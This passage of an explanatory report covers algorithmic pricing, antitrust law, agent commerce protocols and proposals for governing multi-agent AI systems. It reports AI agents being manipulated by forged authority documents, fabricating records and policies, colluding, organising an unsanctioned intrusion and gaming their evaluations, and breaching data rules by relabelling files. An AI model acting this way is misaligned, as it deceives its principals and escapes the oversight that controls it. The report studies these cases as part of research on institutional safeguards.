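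In American rental housing, many landlords get rent recommendations from the same company, RealPage. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used archived surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, adopters charged lower rents and filled more flats than non-adopters with similar buildings in the same city. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and filled fewer. Coordination would give landlords no reason to undercut others in a recession, so the lower rents are good evidence that the software helps them respond to the market.

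The higher rents could come from responsive pricing or coordination. In neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same software, adopters charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Neighbouring landlords' use of a competing product made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that landlords using the same product coordinated, though costs might also have been higher in those neighbourhoods.

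Calder-Wang and Kim therefore tested two theories of how adopters set rents, using a model of how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. Suppose a flat rents for $1,500. If each landlord maximises its own profit, renters' behaviour might imply a markup of $400 and a cost of $1,100. If clients of the same software maximise their joint profit, the markup might be $425 and the cost $1,075. Nobody observes the true cost, but it shouldn't vary with factors that affect only the competition a building faces. The theory whose implied costs vary less with those factors is more credible.

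Calder-Wang and Kim's test favoured a model in which clients of the same product maximise their joint profit, but found no significant evidence of coordination between clients of different products. They estimate the extra markup at $25 a month for each of 4.2 million flats. That comes to $1.26 billion a year, somewhat less than the $1.5 billion they report.

This test can only rank the theories it compares. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), considers another explanation, that pooled data can change rents even if each landlord pursues only its own profit, because each knows more about demand.

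RealPage's software estimates how sensitive demand is to price. If it estimates how many tenants one landlord would lose by raising rents alone, it will recommend competitive rents. It will recommend higher rents if it instead estimates the loss when all its clients raise rents together, because tenants would then have fewer cheap alternatives. Calder-Wang and Kim say it remains unclear which calculation the software uses. Either could be a fixed formula, so the software could coordinate rents without having learned to collude.

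| | German petrol | Online merchants | American flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the software sets prices | Vendors say it learns | Mostly by fixed rules | From statistical estimates of demand |
| Main comparison | Areas where none, some or all stations adopted | Before and after adoption | Adopters and non-adopters, then two theories of pricing |
| Effect on buyers | Margins almost 40% higher if all adopt | Prices 10% lower at first, 11.4% higher after resetting | Lower rents in recession, estimated markup of $25 a month |

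### How many sellers use it

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that landlords use a RealPage algorithm for nearly one in four flats in multifamily housing. The estimate combines census data with RealPage's own usage figures. The share depends heavily on which homes one counts. Calder-Wang and Kim put it at about 10% of all rented homes and over 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 units.

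Firms can use pricing software without handing every decision over to it. Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of RealPage's recommended rents. At those rates, the software in effect sets the rent for 3.4 to 3.8 million of the 4.2 million flats. Vendors' claims imply that most German petrol stations that adopted pricing software let it set prices without intervening.

These figures cover only programs that set prices for sellers. They don't measure how many purchases agents make for buyers, or how much work agents do inside organisations. Vendors' own counts can't supply this information. For example, the pricing company Vendavo reports over 300 deployments worldwide, but calculating an adoption rate would also require the number of firms that could have used its product.

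### A rule for petrol prices

Since 1 April 2026, Germany has allowed petrol stations to cut their prices at any time but raise them only once a day, at noon. Stations had been changing their prices more than 20 times a day, and the government wanted to make prices easier for drivers to follow. Predictable prices help drivers choose when to buy, but they can also help competitors coordinate.

Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, though the effect weakened over time. Morning prices fell relative to the rest of the day, which helps drivers who can choose when to fill up, but others may pay more.

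The evidence of cause is weaker than in the study of software adoption because the rule applied to every station at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. War in Iran had also disrupted oil markets a month earlier. The researchers subtracted wholesale prices to allow for this, but a short period of unusual prices is a poor guide to normal times. They found no significant rise for diesel, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with a rise as large as the one for petrol.

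Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, but its public price reports list only the cheaper half of stations, whereas Germany's list every station. This gives Austrian stations a reason to compete for a place in the listings. Studies of Austria haven't found a clear effect on average prices, so it is unclear whether the difference in design matters.

DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reports that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had raised prices at times the German rule forbids. A consumer service found the breaches in official price data. Anyone can detect a breach in this market, but that alone didn't deter thousands of stations.

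### A shop run by Claude

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, rather than only set its prices as pricing software does. In the first phase, in 2025, the agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and ask Andon Labs' staff to restock the shelves.

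Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but the shop lost money. Claudius turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

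Claudius gave its principal's money to customers, unlike pricing agents that collude. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Anthropic proposed stronger prompts, regular reviews of the business, and better tools for search and for tracking customers. Andon Labs then gave Claudius more advanced tools. Anthropic says these made it more reliable, but its first report doesn't measure the improvement or separate the tools' individual effects.

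Claudius also had an AI supervisor by the time the experiment moved to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by convincing it to embrace its "communist roots" and later by showing it forged board meeting notes that suspended the supervisor's authority. The shop gave away a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

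The forged notes worked because they changed who Claudius thought was in charge. In Ostrom's terms, the journalists had faked a constitutional rule. A supervisor offers little protection if the agent can be persuaded that the supervisor has lost its authority. The till could instead reject any price below cost unless an identified person approved it, which would have blocked both tricks. This kind of control, called regimentation, would work even if Claudius believed the notes, but the shop would also need someone's approval to sell off old stock below cost.

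Over two days in the first phase, Claudius also invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee and told customers that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. As the invented meeting shows, the records that Törnberg wants agents to keep can be false if the agents write them. Automatic logs from the till and messaging system would be a better basis for an appeal.

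### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In Project Vend, people persuaded one agent to disregard its instructions. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, described at the start, about 1,200 agents organised one another, and some 700 of them joined the intrusion into Hugging Face. Their unsanctioned message board held nearly 60 messages and files per agent.

The agents divided up the work, but they also acquired aims that nobody had assigned to them and, according to Törnberg, organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal the answers.

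Organisational sociologists say that formal structures can become "decoupled" from what people in an organisation do. Törnberg sees this decoupling here. OpenAI formally had 1,200 separate agents with separate tasks, but in practice they were a group with its own division of labour. Checking each agent's assigned task would have missed this, because the new aims formed in the messages between agents.

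He also separates collective capability (what a group of agents can accomplish) from collective alignment (whether the group keeps to goals and limits that people have set). Coordination probably let these agents achieve things none could have done alone, but it also led them away from their tasks. Agents that were better at cooperating might have done more damage.

It's puzzling that the agents shared so much, because reasoning models tended to free-ride in the public goods games described earlier, and a useful discovery on a message board is also a public good. This may be because an agent keeps a file after posting it, whereas a player gives up the tokens it contributes. If so, designers can't count on selfishness to keep agents from organising when they lose almost nothing by sharing.

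The incident involved many agents but is only one observation of a group, because the agents read one another's messages and the 700 that joined didn't decide independently. It would also help to know why about 500 didn't join. Designers could study what held them back if they read the plan and declined, but if they never saw it, their absence wouldn't be evidence of restraint.

Törnberg proposes experiments with matched populations of agents under different rules. For example, researchers could run 60 groups in a sealed simulation: 20 with no channel, 20 with an open one and 20 with a monitored one. If shared aims formed in 12 of the open-channel groups but only 3 of the monitored ones, that would be good evidence that monitoring helps. The original incident can't provide this comparison.

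### Which cases come to light

The studies of petrol and rents can estimate an average effect because they cover thousands of sellers, including many that didn't adopt the software. They can't show what two programs sent each other or what a program was calculating, but case reports often can. The messages on the agents' board and Claudius's notes show how things went wrong, which price data would not. However, they don't show how often such things happen.

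Both kinds of evidence come from a selected set of cases. Researchers could study German petrol so closely because every price is public, but public prices also let software detect and punish a competitor's price cut at once. The effect may well be smaller where prices are private, and those markets are the hardest to study. Journals may also prefer striking results. If researchers used the usual 5% threshold to test 20 markets where software had no effect, there would be a 64% chance of finding a significant effect in at least one.

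Selection can distort case reports even more. Suppose 1,000 agents run shops and 50 of them fail badly. If journalists report half of the failures and 1% of the other shops, readers will see about 25 failures and 10 other shops, and may conclude that most such shops fail. A vendor that publishes only its best clients' results creates the opposite impression. The journalists in the newsroom were also trying to make the shop fail, so their success is weak evidence of how it would do with ordinary customers.

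Operators could correct much of this by publishing how many agents they run, for how long, and how many incidents and near misses they record, including months with none. One intrusion in 100 large evaluations would call for a different response from one in 100,000.

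## Laws, technical standards and proposals for governing agent institutions

The studies of petrol and rents inferred coordination from prices, but none could show that competitors had agreed on anything. The lack of such proof can decide a court case, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A seller that decides alone to match a rival's price does not break this rule, even if buyers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

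Judges have a practical reason to require an agreement, since they can order two firms to stop meeting but can't sensibly order a firm to ignore a price that its rival displays in public. So the owners of the two agents that learned to charge 6 instead of 4 probably didn't break American law.

### Pricing software and the search for an agreement

Competitors that share a supplier may or may not be treated as having made an agreement. In August 2025, in Gibson v. Cendyn, a US federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The European Union's Court of Justice was stricter in the 2016 Eturas case. The operator of a booking system had sent travel agencies a message saying that it would cap their discounts, and the court held that agencies that knew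 of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless, for example, they publicly objected. If an AI agent had read the message but its owner hadn't, a court would have to decide whether the owner counted as knowing of it.

RealPage's rent software used landlords' private data. Under a settlement that the US Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents. It could train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check its compliance. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate class action by renters, landlords and property managers agreed to pay more than $141 million.

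California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data. It prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another firm into adopting the method's recommendations. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

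New York's law on rent-setting software, in force since December 2025, covers only housing but requires less proof. A landlord breaks it by knowingly or recklessly following recommendations from software that pools several owners' data. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts speech. A second New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

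None of these measures clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn from public information to keep prices high. A legislature could prohibit the high price itself, but an authority would then have to estimate the competitive price.

### Who answers for an agent's deal

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about the deal. The parties are the people or firms using the programs. If a user wanted to spend at most $500 on a phone but her agent agrees to pay $900, she may owe the $900, especially if the seller had no reason to know her limit. The Act lets her undo some of her own mistakes, such as ordering 11 phones instead of one from a seller's software that gave her no chance to correct the order, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by her agent.

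In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The judges decided whether a mistake invalidated the contracts by asking what the programmer had known when he wrote the code. This test would be harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer writes its individual decisions.

Businesses are also responsible for what their software tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The US Federal Trade Commission said the same year that existing law had no exemption for AI. A shop could therefore face a claim for deception if its agent invents a policy to avoid refunds, as some agents did in the vending-machine experiment.

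Users have less protection against disloyalty. A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty and may not secretly take a commission from the other side. Software cannot owe that duty because it has no legal personality, so the user must rely mainly on her contract with the provider and on consumer and privacy law. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes one such case, filed in November 2026. Two users allege that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, kept sending the company the addresses of pages they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. They are suing under wiretapping and privacy law, and no court has ruled on their claims.

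### Whether a platform can turn an agent away

An agent that acts loyally for a shopper is of little use if online shops can block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can log into a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human user. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising. In March 2026, a judge temporarily barred Comet from Amazon's site under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law.

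The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because the user's own browser communicates with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never contact them directly. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back.

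The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In the same article, law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon could bring claims against shoppers if they are the ones using the site.

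On 20 September, Amazon relied on its terms to block Muse, an agent that Meta had launched that month. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Amazon's complaints were about Meta, but the terms it cited are an agreement with the shopper, and Meta never accepted them.

Muse may also test the limits of the August ruling. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine with its own browser. If Meta operates that machine, Meta's computers contact Amazon's. On the facts before the court, Perplexity's computers did not do this with Comet. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now disputes those facts as well and says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company told the Ninth Circuit. Eslinger (2026),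 in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy running shoes in her size for at most 120, delivered by Friday.

The shop first needs to know what is visiting. Websites traditionally list unwelcome software by name in a public file called robots.txt. In September 2026, Amazon's file disallowed 99 named agents from the entire site, according to Search Engine Journal. But such a file can't enforce anything, and Muse sends no name of its own. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in 2025, agents sign their requests with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature with a published key. A valid signature shows which registered agent sent the request,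 but not whether that agent is loyal to the woman.

Next, the agent has to prove that it may act for her. She could give it her password, but then it could do anything she can. A limited token is safer, and might let the agent place orders but not change her address. The token proves that she allowed the agent to place orders, but it doesn't prove that she wants this pair of shoes.

The shop and her bank then need permission for the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, uses signed "mandates". If she is present, she signs for the exact shoes and price. Otherwise, she signs her conditions in advance, and the agent may buy anything that meets them. This advance mandate is another incomplete contract, because trail shoes at 119 would meet her conditions even if she runs only on roads.

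The signed mandate and the shop's order record the purchase, and would show that the agent paid 150 when its limit was 120. But they needn't show which other shoes the agent looked at, so they couldn't reveal that a manufacturer had paid the agent's provider to favour one brand.

The buyer's remedy depends on what went wrong. If the shoes are counterfeit, she has the same claim against the shop as any other customer. If the agent exceeded its limit, the mandate supports her demand for a refund. American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the bank may reply that she authorised the agent. The trail shoes are the hardest case, because the shop delivered what the mandate allowed. A protocol can preserve evidence for such a dispute, but someone still has to decide who bears the loss.

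| Protocol | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (Anthropic) | Connects an agent to tools and data | Whether the owner wants a particular action |
| Agent2Agent (Google) | Lets agents from different makers exchange tasks | Whether the other agent is honest |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Identifies agents to shops | Whose interests the agent serves |
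| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | Records the buyer's permission | What the buyer meant but didn't write |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Handles checkout, with a payment token limited by shop and amount | Why the agent chose that shop |
| x402 (Coinbase) | Pays for web services in digital currency | Refunds after payment |

### Software that enforces a whole venue's rules

These protocols check single steps. In the 1990s, computer scientists in Barcelona began to design "electronic institutions", in which software enforces the rules of a whole venue. One of their models was a Spanish fish market, where an auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer accepts.

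The designers divided such a market into scenes, such as registration, auction and payment. For each scene, they specified the roles, the messages each role may send and the conditions for moving on. An agent communicates through a program called a governor, which passes on permitted messages and blocks the rest. Because of this regimentation, a buyer can't, for example, bid before registering or leave while still owing money. A related model from 2002, MOISE+, specifies an organisation's roles, how members divide its goals, and what each role must or may do.

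The online institutions that Noriega and colleagues describe continue this work, and the governance graph used in the simulated market has a similar structure. But a governor works best when messages have a fixed form, such as "bid 25". It can enforce the order of moves much more reliably than it can judge what agents mean, because agents that haggle in ordinary language can hide a threat or an offer to collude inside a polite sentence. They can also communicate outside the venue.

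### Four proposals

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how separate agents' markets should be from the human economy. They call these markets a "sandbox economy", whose boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. They expect a highly permeable boundary to emerge by accident unless people design something else. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have caused.

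Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents. Suppose two assistants want the same holiday flat. One could give way in return for agent currency, then spend it on a request that matters more to its user. If regulators limit how much currency people can exchange for money each day, a crash among agents would spread more slowly to the wider economy. The limit wouldn't protect buyers inside the sandbox, where two sellers' agents could still learn to keep prices high. Tomašev and colleagues also note that no single party controls the boundary between the sandbox and the wider economy, so keeping it closed is a collective-action problem.

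Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested particular rules in a scenario where an agent at one organisation holds a confidential file and needs a specialist. The payoff is 10 for sending the file to an outside specialist without permission, 9 for asking for approval first, and between 2 and 10 for using a colleague. The main study ran 384 episodes under each of six regimes, using four models.

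| Regime | File sent in breach of the rule | Task completed within the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| Software guard that reads the file's current label | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Software guard that checks the file's origin | 0% | 95.6% |

The guard that read a file's current label failed only where an agent could change that label, for example by reformatting the file. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 breaches. The guard that checked the file's origin was unaffected by such changes, so it blocked every prohibited attempt.

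The detailed written rule worked as well, although a written prohibition had no reliable effect in the simulated market with the governance graph. One reason for the difference may be that an agent lost only 1 by asking for approval, while colluding firms had more to lose by obeying. Only the agent planning the task made decisions, so the experiment was also simpler than its title suggests. Even with no breaches in 384 episodes, the true breach rate could be almost 1%.

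Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues focus on sanctions in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 ICML workshop position paper. They want institutions to make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than increase punishment. They propose testing this in repeated dilemmas with different models, resources and enforcers. The governance graph meets part of this standard, since its rules are public, its fines rise in steps and its suspensions expire. But the firms had no say in the rules and could not appeal.

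Törnberg has the broadest scheme, with seven principles:

- agents that use a shared resource must contribute to it
- those in authority must account for their decisions and allow appeals
- different bodies should handle tasks that need different standards
- judgements should come from independent and varied sources
- criticism should lead to correction
- people should set the goals and leave the methods to agents
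- institutions should test and revise their own rules

In a journal for AI researchers, the third principle would mean deciding whether a finding is sound separately from deciding how much attention it deserves. The fourth would have reviewers record their opinions before reading anyone else's. Törnberg acknowledges that his rules could fail if agents that must review papers to publish their own write superficial reviews or trade favours.

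| Proposal | Main measure | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | A controlled boundary around agents' markets | Argument and comparison with financial markets |
| Abdullah X | Enforcement that checks where authority came from | A controlled simulation |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Sanctions that people can understand, accept and reverse | A plan for experiments |
| Törnberg | Seven principles | Theory from human institutions, and a working journal but no comparison |

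A fifth proposal, *Governance by Design* (2026), uses the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory to specify sixteen institutions that an internet-wide society of agents should have. The paper acknowledges that its claim that all sixteen are necessary is a design recommendation rather than an empirically validated law.

### Copies and new names

An operator can replace a banned agent with an identical one under another name. If cheating earns a trader 50 and a new account costs 5, a ban won't deter the trader, who can pay the 5 and start again. A marketplace that catches half of all cheats could require a deposit of 120, which cheats lose if caught. Cheating would then cost 60 on average, more than the 50 it earns, but a deposit that large would also keep out a student who wants to sell one bicycle.

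Törnberg would hold the operator accountable. If an operator runs a hundred copies of an agent, suspending one barely affects the operator, but a fine on the operator covers them all. Signing agents' requests helps only if the signature identifies the operator. If a provider uses one signature for a million customers, a shop that blocks it to stop one cheat blocks all the others too. Operators can also set up new companies to avoid penalties, so someone has to check who owns each company.

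These proposals offer no direct evidence on the problem. Abdullah X tested agents that changed a file's label, not their own names.

### Who writes the rules

Amazon's case shows how hard it is to tell a fair rule from a self-serving one. Amazon says that undisclosed agents put customers' accounts at risk, which is a reasonable concern. But it also sells its own shopping agents, and The Paypers reports that it earned more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages.

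One test is whether a platform follows the rule it imposes on others. Amazon says apps that buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, and that an opt-in requirement is standard for food delivery and travel, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Its own Buy for Me tool identifies itself when it shops on other brands' sites, but brands that don't want the tool there have to opt out.

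The proposals could create similar conflicts of interest. Whoever controls the exchange of agent currency in a sandbox could favour some traders. Törnberg warns that giving authority to reviewers with good records may entrench those who already have it, and that appeals may repeat the original bias. He designed and runs MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal that implements five of his principles, and he discloses this as a competing interest. Outsiders can look for favouritism in the journal's public log of decisions, but they still need someone independent who can overturn a decision. None of the four proposals includes a test of how to keep that person independent.

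### When enforcement blocks useful work

A guard that stopped every risky task would be perfectly safe but useless. In 51 episodes of the study by Abdullah X, the guard that checked a file's origin blocked at least one attempt, then let the agent try something else. The agent finished the task within the rules in 44 of those episodes.

Without any rule, 332 episodes ended in a permitted completion and 46 in a breach. If every breach also finished the task, agents finished 378 tasks without a rule and 367 with the guard, so the guard prevented 46 breaches but left about 11 more tasks unfinished. That trade-off is worthwhile for medical records but perhaps not for less sensitive information, such as a lunch menu.

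Publishing a limit can also lead agents to request more than they need. In a second experiment by Abdullah X, four agents asked for shares of a computer's capacity, and software capped each request at 30 units. Among agents that were told to maximise everyone's welfare and needed less than 30 units, the share asking for exactly 30 rose from 0.8% when the cap was hidden to 6.3% when it was visible. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced that share to zero.

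Lawmakers face the same choice on a larger scale in competition law. Landlords who used pricing software cut their rents in the recession, so a ban on the software might have left some flats more expensive and empty. California prohibits conspiracy and coercion through shared software but allows firms to use it in other ways, which preserves that benefit. New York's stricter rule is easier to enforce but may also stop landlords from using pooled data to lower rents when demand falls.
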